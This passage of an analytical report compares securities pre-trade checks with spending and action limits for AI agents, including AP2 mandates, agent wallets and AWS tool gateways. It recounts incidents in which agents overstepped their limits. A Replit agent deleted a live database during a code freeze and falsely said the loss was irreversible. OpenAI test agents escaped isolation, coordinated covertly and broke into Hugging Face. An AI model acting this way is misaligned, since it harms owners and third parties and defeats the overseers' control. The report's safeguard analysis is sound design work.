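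The rule against frequent cancellation reduced trading more in longer sessions. In a 12-minute session, a large market maker traded an average of 52 lots with the aggregate gate and 61 without it. In an hour, it traded 74 with the gate and 301 without, because the gate blocked it repeatedly. Supporters of naked access had complained that filters would hinder firms that post and cancel many orders, and this result supports their complaint for one badly chosen limit. Sonnet's 15% may therefore be too low for an agent that makes markets all day, since Sonnet's sessions lasted only 12 minutes.

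The equivalent for an agent that buys office supplies would be a limit on cancelled orders. Such an agent might reserve goods at several shops while comparing them and then cancel all but one order, and a gateway that counted cancellations would soon treat it as out of control.

### How much weight the two studies can bear

TradeGauntlet has some strengths as an experiment. Nandi and colleagues fixed the plan for the Claude sessions before running them, used the same price movements with and without the gates, and saved every reply so that others can replay the sessions. They left out 7 to 8% of the sessions because the model's answer was unreadable.

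Its market is also invented. In one version, prices jump when buy orders exceed sell orders by an amount the researchers chose. In another, they estimated how prices respond to orders using data from five Nasdaq stocks on a single day in June 2012. These assumptions strongly affect the estimates of how well a cap prevents manipulation. They matter less for Claude, because changing the price response made no detectable difference to either model's self-trades or market making.

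Neither study covers many models. The market experiment used three, and all the traders in TradeGauntlet came from one company. The gap between Luna and DeepSeek is large enough that a fourth model could behave quite differently. A broker also cannot assume that a new version of a model will trade like the old one.

The two studies also don't fully settle which limits to use. Wang and Saxena tried a looser freeze and got nearly the same protection with fewer interruptions, but only in their own simulated market. Neither study tested a limit on real customers' agents. A broker could test the freeze without risk by letting every order through for a few months, recording the ones the freeze would have stopped, and asking a sample of customers whether they had wanted those trades.

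## Runaway agents outside securities markets, 2025 and 2026

AI agents that rent computers, give away tokens or change databases may face no checkpoint, or their owners may never have set up the one available. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 differ in how fast the damage occurred and what could have stopped it. None involved securities, so the market access rule did not apply.

### A cloud bill that grew for a day

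In May 2026 someone gave an AI agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyists' network called DN42. By community estimates, a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The agent rented five machines with 48 processors each, plus supporting services. It then applied its launch template repeatedly, and each time AWS set up another copy. The owner found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) took these details from a write-up by the network engineer Lan Tian, who had the chat logs.

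Every launch was a request to AWS, so AWS could have refused it, but the owner's credential allowed any number of machines of any type. AWS offers budgets that trigger an action when spending passes a set amount, but they rely on billing data that can be 24 hours old.

To see how much that delay matters, suppose that the agent added copies at a steady pace for 24 hours and that every copy kept running. The bill would then grow with the square of the time:

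bill after *t* hours = $6,531 × (*t* ÷ 24)²

The table shows when a $100 limit would have shut everything down, depending on the age of the spending data.

| Age of the data | Limit trips after | Bill by then |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 3 hours | $100 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | $180 |
| 24 hours | 27 hours | $8,200 |

With day-old data, the limit would have tripped after the owner had already seen the charge.

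A limit that only refused new launches would also have worked poorly. The machines already running after three hours would have kept costing about $68 an hour, bringing the bill to about $1,500 by the end of the day. The credit threshold in the market access rule has the same gap, because it blocks new orders but doesn't cancel open ones.

Limits that do not depend on billing data could have taken effect much sooner. A limit of one copy of the template would have blocked the second copy, and a ban on large machines would have blocked the first launch, before the agent had spent anything. AWS already lets account owners ban large machines. Its activity log also records a launch within minutes, although the cost can take up to a day to appear.

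InfoQ also described a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month until attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 of AI model use in a day. This was theft rather than a runaway agent, but the keys gave access to every model AWS offered, although the agency's chatbot needed only a cheap one. A list of permitted models would have made the theft less costly.

An ordinary budget works better against slow overspending. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job that used Anthropic's Claude to match author records with product listings. The job ran 860% over budget and nobody noticed for five months, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Those figures imply a budget of about $187,500, which the job would have used up in about 16 days at a steady pace, so a hard stop would have worked even with day-old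 data. TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude* reported that Amazon had confirmed the spending. The job may not have involved an agent.

A more widely repeated story, of four agents running up $47,000 over eleven days, is weaker evidence. Anhaia acknowledged in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that it goes back to a post on Medium.

### A gift a thousand times too large

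On 21 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde with $50,000 of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and the goal of turning it into $1 million by trading. "Told him make no mistakes," Pash wrote in a post that HODL FM quoted. The agent also held a large amount of LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token traded mostly as a joke) named after it.

Within about three days, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, saying an uncle needed medical treatment. The agent was going to send the same value in LOBSTAR, about 52,439 tokens, but it sent 52,439,283, or 5% of all LOBSTAR in existence, according to the crypto news site ChainCatcher. COIN360 reported from blockchain records that the agent sent its entire holding of the token in one transfer.

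Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* valued the gift at about $250,000 but reported that the recipient could sell only about $40,000 of the tokens because there were too few buyers. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) valued it at $441,000. Nobody appears to have reversed the transfer.

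Pash blamed a chain of operational errors and ruled out prompt injection, according to ChainCatcher's summary of his account. ForkLog reported one X user's guess that the wrong number came from the agent misreading a raw figure from the software it was using, which would resemble the Citigroup trader's mistake over units. The Bitcoin Street Journal instead described a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance, so that it mistook all its tokens for a recent purchase.

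A blockchain checks that the sender has the tokens and has signed the transfer, but not whether the amount makes sense. The press reports describe no other check between the agent and the blockchain. The intended gift was a thousandth of what the agent sent, so it was worth $250 to $441. A cap of $1,000 per transfer, which some agent wallets now offer, would have blocked the mistaken transfer but still allowed the $500 rewards that the agent sent to other users in the following hours. A limit on the number of transfers would not have helped because the whole loss came from one transfer.

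A dollar cap needs a price, and prices for a token like this are unreliable. Every estimate of this transfer's value was far above $1,000, but a price source can also fail, as Citigroup's did. A cap set as a share of the balance needs no price. The intended gift was 0.1% of the agent's LOBSTAR, so a 1% cap would have allowed it and blocked the mistaken transfer. The wallet would have to read the balance from the blockchain, because the agent's own figure may have been the source of the error.

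### One command against a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, barring any changes, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent then deleted his live database (SFist, 2025; Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable" in a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

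Both of Lemkin's orders were text for the agent to read, so neither could block a command. The database could have rejected the deletion, but the agent evidently had permission to delete.

To stop the agent before it deleted anything, the gateway would have needed to check the type of action and refuse any command that deletes data from the live database, or hold it until Lemkin approved. Limits on spending or the number of commands would not have helped, because deleting records costs almost nothing and takes only a few commands, far fewer than an agent sends in an ordinary hour of programming.

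Such a check belongs at the database, because an agent can run a harmlessly named script that deletes data. For the same reason, Knight's check on orders needed to come after its router. The database could also count how many records a command would remove. The lost database had thousands of entries, according to Tom's Hardware, so a limit of 100 deleted records an hour would have protected most of it.

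The agent also told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, and he could have lost the data for good if he had accepted that. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, according to the blog of software engineer Vanlightly. An owner should ask someone other than the agent whether a mistake is reversible. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of why it deleted the data, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause.

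### Agents that got around their restrictions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions. They set up a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, Forlini (2026) covered findings from three organizations in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

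Two of them, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had investigated together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

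| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage in an internal OpenAI service |
| 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, tests resume, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10 | Agents find other people's Hugging Face credentials online |
| 11 | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
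| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a kill switch would have been useless for most of that time. One OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was. Similarly, Knight's staff had 97 emails about Power Peg before the market opened.

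The internal service was the closest thing to a gateway. OpenAI let the agents use it to download software, but they also used it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. A gateway is a program too, so a capable agent may find flaws in it.

A spending limit would not have applied because the agents bought nothing. A limit on the number of messages would have been hard to set because the 70,000 messages come to about 58 per agent over five days, which would not look unusual for software that constantly sends requests. The agents were meant to work alone, so the correct limit on messages between them was zero, but a gateway cannot enforce that limit on a channel its operator does not know about. Hugging Face could not limit OpenAI's agents as a group either, since they used other people's credentials.

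OpenAI controlled the computers that ran the models, and a limit on those computers would have worked whichever route the agents took. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort were the main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the coordinators they had identified, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell significantly.

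A limit on each run's computing time would probably have reduced the damage, but it would not have capped the agents' total activity, because a new agent could read the board and continue an earlier one's work. OpenAI would also have needed a limit for the whole test. Even a limit of a few hours might have come too late to keep the agents apart, since more than 50 had joined the board within hours of its first message.

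### Which limit fits which incident

The table compares how each kind of limit would have worked, assuming it was in place and the agent could not change it.

| Incident | Money limit | Count limit | Check on the type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | Stops it within hours, if the data is current | Refuses the second copy | Refuses the first large machine |
| Token gift | Refuses it | Allows it | Refuses it only if it holds every transfer |
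| Deleted database | Allows it | Refuses it only if it counts records | Refuses it |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Does not apply | Works only on computing time | Misses actions outside the gateway |

Money and count limits catch harm that adds up in a quantity the gateway can measure, such as dollars, tokens or machines. They are the controls most similar to the checks in the market access rule, and they have the same weaknesses, including stale data and limits set too high.

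Destructive commands need a check on the type of action because a single command can do all the damage. These checks are harder to get right than a price filter. An agent that clears out old customer records has to delete things, so a ban on deletion would stop it from working, and people asked to approve each deletion would soon do so out of habit. A ban would cause less trouble if it covered only the live database and let the agent delete test data.

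AWS and Lemkin's database could have refused the damaging requests with existing technology. In both cases the agent had more permission than it needed, and no regulator or examiner was there to object. A mandatory gateway would help most with incidents like these, where the agent sends its requests through the normal channel and doesn't try to avoid checks.

A gateway cannot check an action that an agent takes by another route. Brokers mostly avoid this problem because only they can join an exchange. The Hugging Face agents were unusually capable and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, so most agents in use in 2026 would be less likely to get around a gateway. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

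## Limits that existing agent wallets and tool gateways apply

Lobstar Wilde could give away all its tokens because nothing outside the agent checked the amount. By 2026 several companies offered limits that work outside the model. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts them in a signed document that goes with each payment. Coinbase builds them into the wallet that holds the money, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies them at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

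### A spending limit that the user signs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. It does not move money. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*.

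A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Both start as "open" mandates that contain the user's limits. The agent then adds a "closed" version of each for one specific purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example with a $200 cap, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* shows the purchase itself, a pair of sneakers for $199. With the user away, the purchase would go like this:

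| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Drafts the open mandates: one pair of sneakers, from one shop, for at most $200, within one hour |
| 2 | User | Reads the limits on a trusted screen and approves them, for example with a fingerprint |
| 3 | Shop | Signs a cart with a total of $199 |
| 4 | Agent | Signs the closed mandates for $199 |
| 5 | Credential provider, which holds the card details | Checks the amount and the shop, then issues a payment token |
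| 6 | Shop | Checks the goods against the checkout mandate and starts the payment |
| 7 | Payment processor | Checks that the token matches this purchase and returns a signed receipt |

If the sneakers cost $210, the credential provider would have to refuse in step 5. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* then requires it to send the agent a receipt with an error. The shop or the credential provider can also answer "unresolved_constraint", which brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

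The agent cannot raise the limit after step 2, because any change would invalidate the signature. The open mandate also names the agent's key, so another program that copied the mandate could not use it. The weak point is step 1, in which the agent drafts the limits. If it wrote $2,000 instead of $200, only the user could catch the mistake, and the user might approve it anyway, as the Citigroup trader did by clicking "OK" on a similar screen.

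### Budgets and repeated payments in AP2

A payment mandate can also limit the dates, the shops, the cards, the total budget and how often the agent pays. The budget check is simple:

earlier payments under this mandate + new payment ≤ budget

A $1,000 budget would stop the dental practice's repeated glove orders at the sixth, as would a $1,000 weekly limit. If the mandate also allowed only one payment a week, it would stop them at the second.

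Budget and repeat-limit checks depend on a record of earlier payments, which not every product keeps for this purpose. The documentation of FARIGATE, a small vendor whose gateway checks AP2 mandates, lists enforcing both limits as future work. Each budget covers only one mandate, so an agent with two $1,000 mandates can spend $2,000.

AP2's documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the cap on a single payment in cents, so 20000 means $200, but one example gives a cap of 100.50. Its example of a budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who wrote a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, might allow $100,000, a mistake similar to the Citigroup trader's.

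eBay researchers Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that the earlier version of AP2 did not require mandates to be single-use. An agent's software could retry a payment and pay again each time until the mandate expired. The researchers wrote a checker that records a one-time number from each mandate and refuses that number if it appears again. It also refuses a mandate that someone has redirected to another shop.

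In the simulation, the new checker stopped every attack. A checker that followed only AP2's written rules stopped none, which was predictable because it could not detect repeats. The more useful result is that each check took only about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second.

A one-time number avoids the brokers' problem of guessing whether two identical orders are a mistake. But it only catches a mandate that is sent again. If the practice's agent decided that its order was lost and signed a new mandate, that mandate would have a new number, and only the weekly limit or the budget would stop the second payment.

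Version 0.2 makes the shopping agent responsible for preventing double payments. The agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code should check each purchase before it is signed with the agent's key. That is safer than trusting the language model, but the code would still be on the agent's side of the transaction.

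AP2 also allows one company to fill several or all of the roles, so the company that makes the agent could run the trusted screen and hold the card details. The SEC refused to let brokers rely on checks their customers had built, but AP2 users have no similar guarantee that the checks are independent of the agent's maker.

### A wallet with caps

Coinbase's agent wallets hold USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. Agents can use them to pay for online services through x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. According to Coinbase, the owner caps how much the agent can spend per call and per session. The agent cannot change these caps or add money. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* states that the private key, which authorizes payments, stays in the company's systems and never reaches the model.

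Suppose the dental practice's agent pays a price-comparison service 10 cents per lookup, and the owner has set caps of 50 cents per call and $5 per session. The service quotes its price, the agent asks the wallet to pay, and the wallet checks the price against both caps. It would refuse a $2 lookup. If the agent got stuck repeating the 10-cent lookup, the wallet would pay for 50 and refuse the next. Coinbase's guide to these limits does not specify what message the agent receives after a refusal.

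A session cap presumably resets with each new session, so an agent that ran 20 sessions a day under a $5 cap could spend $100 a day. The wallet's balance is the final limit, as it is in Robinhood's agent accounts.

In this version the agent can pay only for x402 services, so it could not send a gift to a stranger as Lobstar Wilde did. Coinbase also offers a command-line version that can send payments and tips. In that version, the caps would determine whether the same gift went through. Neither cap covers money that the agent spends through another company.

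Other wallet makers count spending differently:

- Circle's *Custom policies* requires four caps for its transfer limits: per transaction, day, week and month. They can cover all the Ethereum-compatible blockchains that Circle supports, and starting a new session would not reset them.
- Dakota has separate caps for each payee and for the agent as a whole. It counts a scheduled payment before the money leaves.
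- Cobo's *Spend limits* describes caps that nobody can change once the owner's agreement with the agent takes effect.

Circle also counts a token approval, which lets another program withdraw tokens, against the spending limit at its full amount as soon as the agent submits it. The SEC told brokers to count orders in much the same way, before they are executed. To change a limit, the owner has to enter a code that Circle sends by email. This protects the limit only if the agent cannot read the owner's inbox, and many people would want an assistant to read it.

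### A gateway that tests every tool call

AWS's Bedrock AgentCore gateway can check any action that an agent takes through a tool, including actions that spend no money. Its policy feature has been available in thirteen AWS regions since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The company that runs the agent writes the policies, either in a language called Cedar or in plain English that a model translates into Cedar.

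A sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets an agent process a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The gateway would treat requests as follows:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| John, $450 | Allowed | Right user, and below $500 |
| John, $500 | Refused | Not below $500 |
| Maria, $50 | Refused | Wrong user |
| John, $450, ten times | Allowed each time | The policy has no record of earlier refunds |

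The user's name comes from the login, so the model cannot invent it. The model supplies the amount, but the gateway checks the figure in the actual request. Once a company attaches policies to the gateway, the gateway refuses everything they do not allow.

The ten refunds come to $4,500. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar leaves out loops and stored information, which keeps decisions fast and predictable. Therefore, a policy cannot keep a running total. A company could add one with its own code, which the gateway can run before or after each call, according to *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub. AWS also has a separate payment service for agents. *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore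 payments*, another post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, gives runaway spending and unexpected retries as reasons to enforce spending limits outside the model.

The gateway hides tools that the policies would always refuse. A medical practice could use this to hide the tool for deleting patient records from its agent, and a model that guessed the tool's name would still be refused. For other refusals, AWS says that the gateway logs the denial but does not specify the wording the agent receives. PolicyLayer's *policy_list* describes a comparable gateway that returns a policy-violation error and lets the operator add a reason.

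Giving the reason for a refusal, such as "Refunds must be below $500", helps an honest agent ask for approval, but it also shows an agent intent on finishing its task that it could split a $900 refund in two. With no running total, both halves would pass.

The policies apply only to calls that go through the gateway. An agent with full access to an AWS account, like the one that ran up the $6,531 bill, could call AWS directly and could presumably also edit the policies.

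### Why the test is a fixed program

A second language model could judge whether each request matches the owner's wishes. It might catch mistakes that a simple limit would miss, such as an order for the wrong gloves. But its answers can vary, and text planted on a web page might mislead both it and the agent. AWS argues that a model cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits. AP2 requires fixed code for every check, even at a firm that uses a language model for everything else.

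A fixed program that refuses a $301 order once will refuse the same order every time. A model that wrongly approved 1% of such orders might look reliable in a short test, but it would let through about five of the 480 orders that the dental practice's agent sends in eight hours, assuming each answer is independent.

Another program can also analyze the rules before anyone uses them. AWS's tool flags a policy that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", which would refuse everyone. It also shows whether a change makes a policy looser. In one of AWS's examples, a policy bans bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and a developer adds a second condition so that the ban applies only to orders above 200 units. Although it adds a condition, the edit loosens the policy, and an order for 73 units would now get the discount. A comparison of this kind might have shown Citigroup that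 its router change had switched off the duplicate filter.

The tool cannot check whether a limit is sensible. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock was consistent but far too high.

An AWS policy can use another AWS service, Guardrails, to score a request from 0 to 1 and then compare the score with a threshold, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows. This introduces some uncertainty because the decision is only as reliable as the score, even though the comparison is fixed.

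### Limits as statements to prove

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, April 2026) proposes a stricter version of the fixed check for financial agents. The system would turn each limit into a formal statement in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and would allow an action only if Lean proved that it met every limit.

In the paper's example, a compliance officer writes that the agent must not make trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI model made by the company Harmonic, translates the sentence into Lean code in advance. Later the agent asks to buy 50,000 Apple shares. If the shares cost $200 each and the firm has $80 million available, the statement to prove is:

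50,000 × $200 ≤ 10% × $80,000,000

The $10 million order exceeds the $8 million limit, so Lean finds no proof that it complies and the system blocks it. With $120 million available, the limit would be $12 million and the order would go through.

For a single limit, an ordinary comparison gives the same answer as a proof. Proofs become more useful when many rules interact and someone needs to know that no combination leaves a gap. AWS, for example, uses Lean to prove that a Cedar rule forbidding an action always overrides one that allows it.

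Rashie presents a design and a plan but does not test the system. The figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of Cedar. The paper also claims, without evidence, that the system "directly" satisfies the market access rule and would make firms "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

The most serious difficulty is translating the policy into a formal statement. Lean can prove that an order meets the statement, but not that the statement matches what the compliance officer meant. The 10% sentence could be read as a limit on each trade or on the day's total. If the code limited each trade to 10% of the remaining capital, ten trades could use 65% of the firm's money, each with a valid proof.

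Rashie identifies the translation as the system's main vulnerability, since an attacker might trick the model into giving a forbidden action a permitted name. In the plan's first stage, the system would judge completed trades, and its decisions would be compared with those of human reviewers. This would measure the translation errors and be a sensible test for any new gateway.

The paper also misreads the rule's "exclusive control" requirement, arguing that a language-model filter fails it because the filter might let a bad order through. That requirement concerns who operates the checks, and the rule asks for controls that are "reasonably designed", not perfect. The paper also wrongly places the rule's adoption after Knight Capital's loss, which happened almost two years later.

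### How the limits compare with the rule's checks

The table sets the main checks that brokers must run beside the nearest equivalent in each product.

| Market access rule | AP2 | Coinbase wallet | AWS policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total exposure | Budget for one mandate | Cap for one session | Needs added code |
| Limit on one order's size | Cap on each payment | Cap on each call | Condition on the request |
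| Filter for repeats | Limit on how often the agent pays | Session cap only | Needs added code |
| Ban on certain securities | Lists of allowed shops and goods | x402 services only, in one version | Ban on certain tools |
| Approved users only | User's signature and agent's key | Owner's control of the settings | User's login |
| Checks under the broker's sole control | One firm may fill every role | Owner sets caps, Coinbase applies them | Customer writes its own policies |

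All three handle a single oversized request well, but they are weaker at limiting totals, which matter most when an agent gets out of control. The practice could give its agent a $1,000 mandate, a wallet with $500 and a refund tool, and no one would track the combined total.

None of these limits checks a price against the market. A broker can reject an order priced far from the current quote, but a $300 cap would let the practice pay $290 for one box of gloves. Gloves have no official quote, so a gateway would have to compare the price with past purchases or with prices from several shops.

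### No one has to use them

All these limits are optional. AP2's specification sets mandatory requirements, but they bind only firms that adopt the protocol. AWS checks an agent's calls only if the customer sends them through the gateway and attaches a policy.

The market access rule requires checks on securities orders. Other official guidance covers some uses of AI but not most purchases. According to Rashie, FINRA stated in its 2026 oversight report that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, so brokers must supervise these tools. The paper also cites the US consumer finance regulator's position that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when an algorithm made the decision. Both positions concern financial firms, and neither would require a dental practice to set a spending limit for its agent.

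Payment companies could make limits compulsory by contract. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its sign-in standards, is continuing work on AP2. According to PayPal, trust in the protocol currently depends on signed mandates and lists of approved participants. If card networks accepted agents' payments only with a mandate, they would control access much as an exchange does by admitting only brokers.

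MetaMask's *Architecture* says that the company covers losses of up to $10,000 a month, subject to conditions, on agents' transactions that its system judged safe. This gives MetaMask another reason to be strict, because it loses its own money if its checks are too loose, as a broker does when a customer cannot pay.

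## What a mandatory agent gateway would have to check

AP2, Coinbase's wallets and AWS's gateway limit only the agents of people who choose to use them. A law that made a gateway compulsory would have to specify what the gateway checks and who is responsible for it. The market access rule supplies most of the checks. Nearly all of them have a clear equivalent when an agent pays for something, but several have a poor equivalent or none when it sends an email or deletes a file.

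| Market access rule | Payment | Email | Deleted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's identifier | Verified owner of the card or account | Sender's address | Login that gave the command |
| Credit or capital threshold | Total spending per owner | No money value, so count recipients | No money value, so count records |
| Price and size filter | Past prices and other sellers' prices | No reference price | No reference price |
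| Duplicate filter | Same payee and amount within a set time | Same text to the same person | Little use |
| Banned securities | Banned payees and goods | Banned recipients and attachments | Protected folders |
| Direct and exclusive control | Gateway's operator | The same | The same |
| Annual review and certificate | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Whose agent it is

A trading venue can tell from the MPID which broker is responsible for an order. A shop sees only the name and card details that an agent submits, so it may not notice that two requests under different names come from the same owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every agent an identifier that nobody can forge, which a central directory would link to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The link would extend to agents that other agents create. Otherwise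 an agent that had used up its limit could create another agent with a fresh limit.

Companies already sell identity systems for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) examined one from the software company WSO2 that records an owner, a purpose and a risk level for each agent. The platform's operator fills in these fields, which need not refer to a registered person or company. The system also has no way to assign liability for what the agent does. An MPID is useful because the venue has already admitted the broker behind it, so an agent's identifier would need a similar admission step.

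In a July 2026 public comment to the SEC, *Agentic Order-Flow Accountability, Correlated AI-Herd Risk, and Phased Readiness for 24-Hour Trading*, independent researcher Li (2026) suggested that brokers keep a private record for every system that sets important terms of an order without a person's approval at the time. The record would show which system acted, on whose authority, within what limits and on what information, and how the firm could have stopped it. The requirement would depend on what the system does, whether or not its seller calls it AI. By the same test, an agent that picks the supplier and the price would need a gateway, but a standing order that pays the practice's rent would not.

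### Totals, prices and repeats

The credit threshold translates most easily. *The Missing Layer* (2026), a paper on written specifications for AI oversight, gives this condition for an agent that books travel:

charges committed in this session ≤ user's budget for the session

The sum includes a booking as soon as the agent commits to it, much as the SEC told brokers to count orders when customers enter them. The specification also requires the user to confirm any payment above a set amount within 60 seconds. Both conditions apply regardless of what the agent reads, so text that a fraudster plants in search results might change which hotel the agent books but not how much it can spend in total.

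*APEX* (2026) applies a daily budget and per-request limits to agents that pay for online services call by call. The agents pay in ordinary money, for example through India's instant payment system, whereas most such experiments use digital tokens. A compulsory threshold would have to cover all of an owner's agents, as well as a set period such as a session or a day. The gateway in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tracks spending per task, per agent and per user. When a task exceeds its budget, the gateway ends the whole chain of calls, whereas a broker's threshold only rejects further orders.

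A price filter needs a reference price. If the practice has paid between $8.80 and $9.20 for a box of gloves, a gateway could refuse any price above $13.50, which is 50% more than the usual $9. The filter has no reference price when the practice buys its first X-ray machine, so the gateway would have to ask the owner.

Duplicate filters for agents also have to handle loops. Suppose one agent asks a second for a quote, the second asks a third, and the third asks the first. Each request has a different sender and wording, so a filter that looks for identical requests might miss the loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests counting how many times a request has passed from one agent to another and refusing it beyond a limit such as five.

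The list of banned securities becomes a list of prohibited payees, goods and tools. Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent register a role, such as data analyst, and get access only to the tools and data that role needs. A less strict check would limit how much an agent can send to one payee. Xia and colleagues include caps on the share of a portfolio in any one stock among the usual pre-trade controls. A gateway could similarly cap spending with a supplier the agent has never used at 10% of its budget, which would reduce the loss if the supplier were fraudulent.

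### Actions that have no price

In *Useful Is Not Governable*, meelod uses Knight Capital as a lesson for AI agents and then explains where the comparison fails. A position limit has one clear meaning in trading, but the equivalent for an agent could be a limit on messages, spending, access to sensitive data or irreversible actions, depending on the job. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, warns that a single planted instruction could make an office agent send mass emails, delete data or misuse passwords. These actions have no notional value for a gateway to add up.

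A gateway can sometimes limit a count instead of an amount of money, if it counts the right thing. Suppose the dental practice sends 40 appointment reminders a day and sets a limit of 100 emails. A faulty agent could still send one email to all 3,000 patients, which counts as a single message. A limit of 100 recipients would stop it. Neither limit would stop the agent from emailing the patient list to a stranger, so the gateway would also need to check the contents. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), a report on one large organization's AI gateway, says that its detector for sensitive data is more accurate for some types of data than for others, so it reduces leaks but does not eliminate them.

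The gateway could move deleted files to a holding folder for 30 days and report to the agent that they are gone, rather than decide whether a deletion is too large. The practice could then recover from a mistaken deletion of any size. Brokers have no equivalent option for trades. The gateway would need an exception for patients who have a legal right to have their data erased immediately.

For other actions, meelod distinguishes between what a system can propose, prepare, or carry out with approval, and what it should never do. The practice's agent might propose a new price list, prepare a letter to all patients and issue refunds after approval, but have no command for changing medical records. Someone has to decide on each type of action in advance, but doesn't have to put a price on it. meelod warns that agents tend to gain new powers gradually, each added for convenience.

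Some harm cannot be measured in money and does not happen at a particular moment when a gateway could block it. A biased hiring tool, for example, can reject one applicant after another without any single decision looking unusual. Meelod accepts that finance is a poor model for such cases and recommends borrowing its questions, such as who owns each limit, rather than its mechanisms. That is sensible, but it implies that a mandatory gateway would do little for these uses.

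### Who sets the limits and who tests them

The market access rule gives the broker sole control of the limits because the broker may have to pay if the customer cannot. When an agent buys gloves, the practice bears any loss, and only the practice knows how much it wants to spend. A gateway rule would therefore have to let the owner set the limit and require the operator to enforce it, accepting changes only through a login that the agent cannot use.

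An annual certificate alone would not be enough for agents. As meelod points out, an agent's behavior can change when its developer updates the model, the owner adds a tool or a supplier changes its product. A review done in March may therefore be out of date by June, so the operator should also test the gateway after each such change. Nandi and colleagues suggest running a new prompt, model or limit through a fixed set of scenarios and recording what the agent attempted, why the gate accepted or rejected it, and what happened next. They note that FINRA recommends testing by people who did not write the code, and that their own study did not meet that standard.

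Certificates also depend on records. ssavitt argues in *The Blueprint Already Exists* that financial markets already offer a model for holding AI agents to account. An investigator cannot reconstruct an automated decision from its result alone, so the record must include the inputs, the conditions at the time and the rule or model that produced the decision. A gateway would therefore have to save each decision along with the limit in force when it was made.

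### Two hundred agents with one owner

Suppose a wholesaler runs 200 purchasing agents and a bad update makes each one place a faulty $400 order every two seconds. Every order looks normal. Together they come to:

200 agents × $400 ÷ 2 seconds = $40,000 a second

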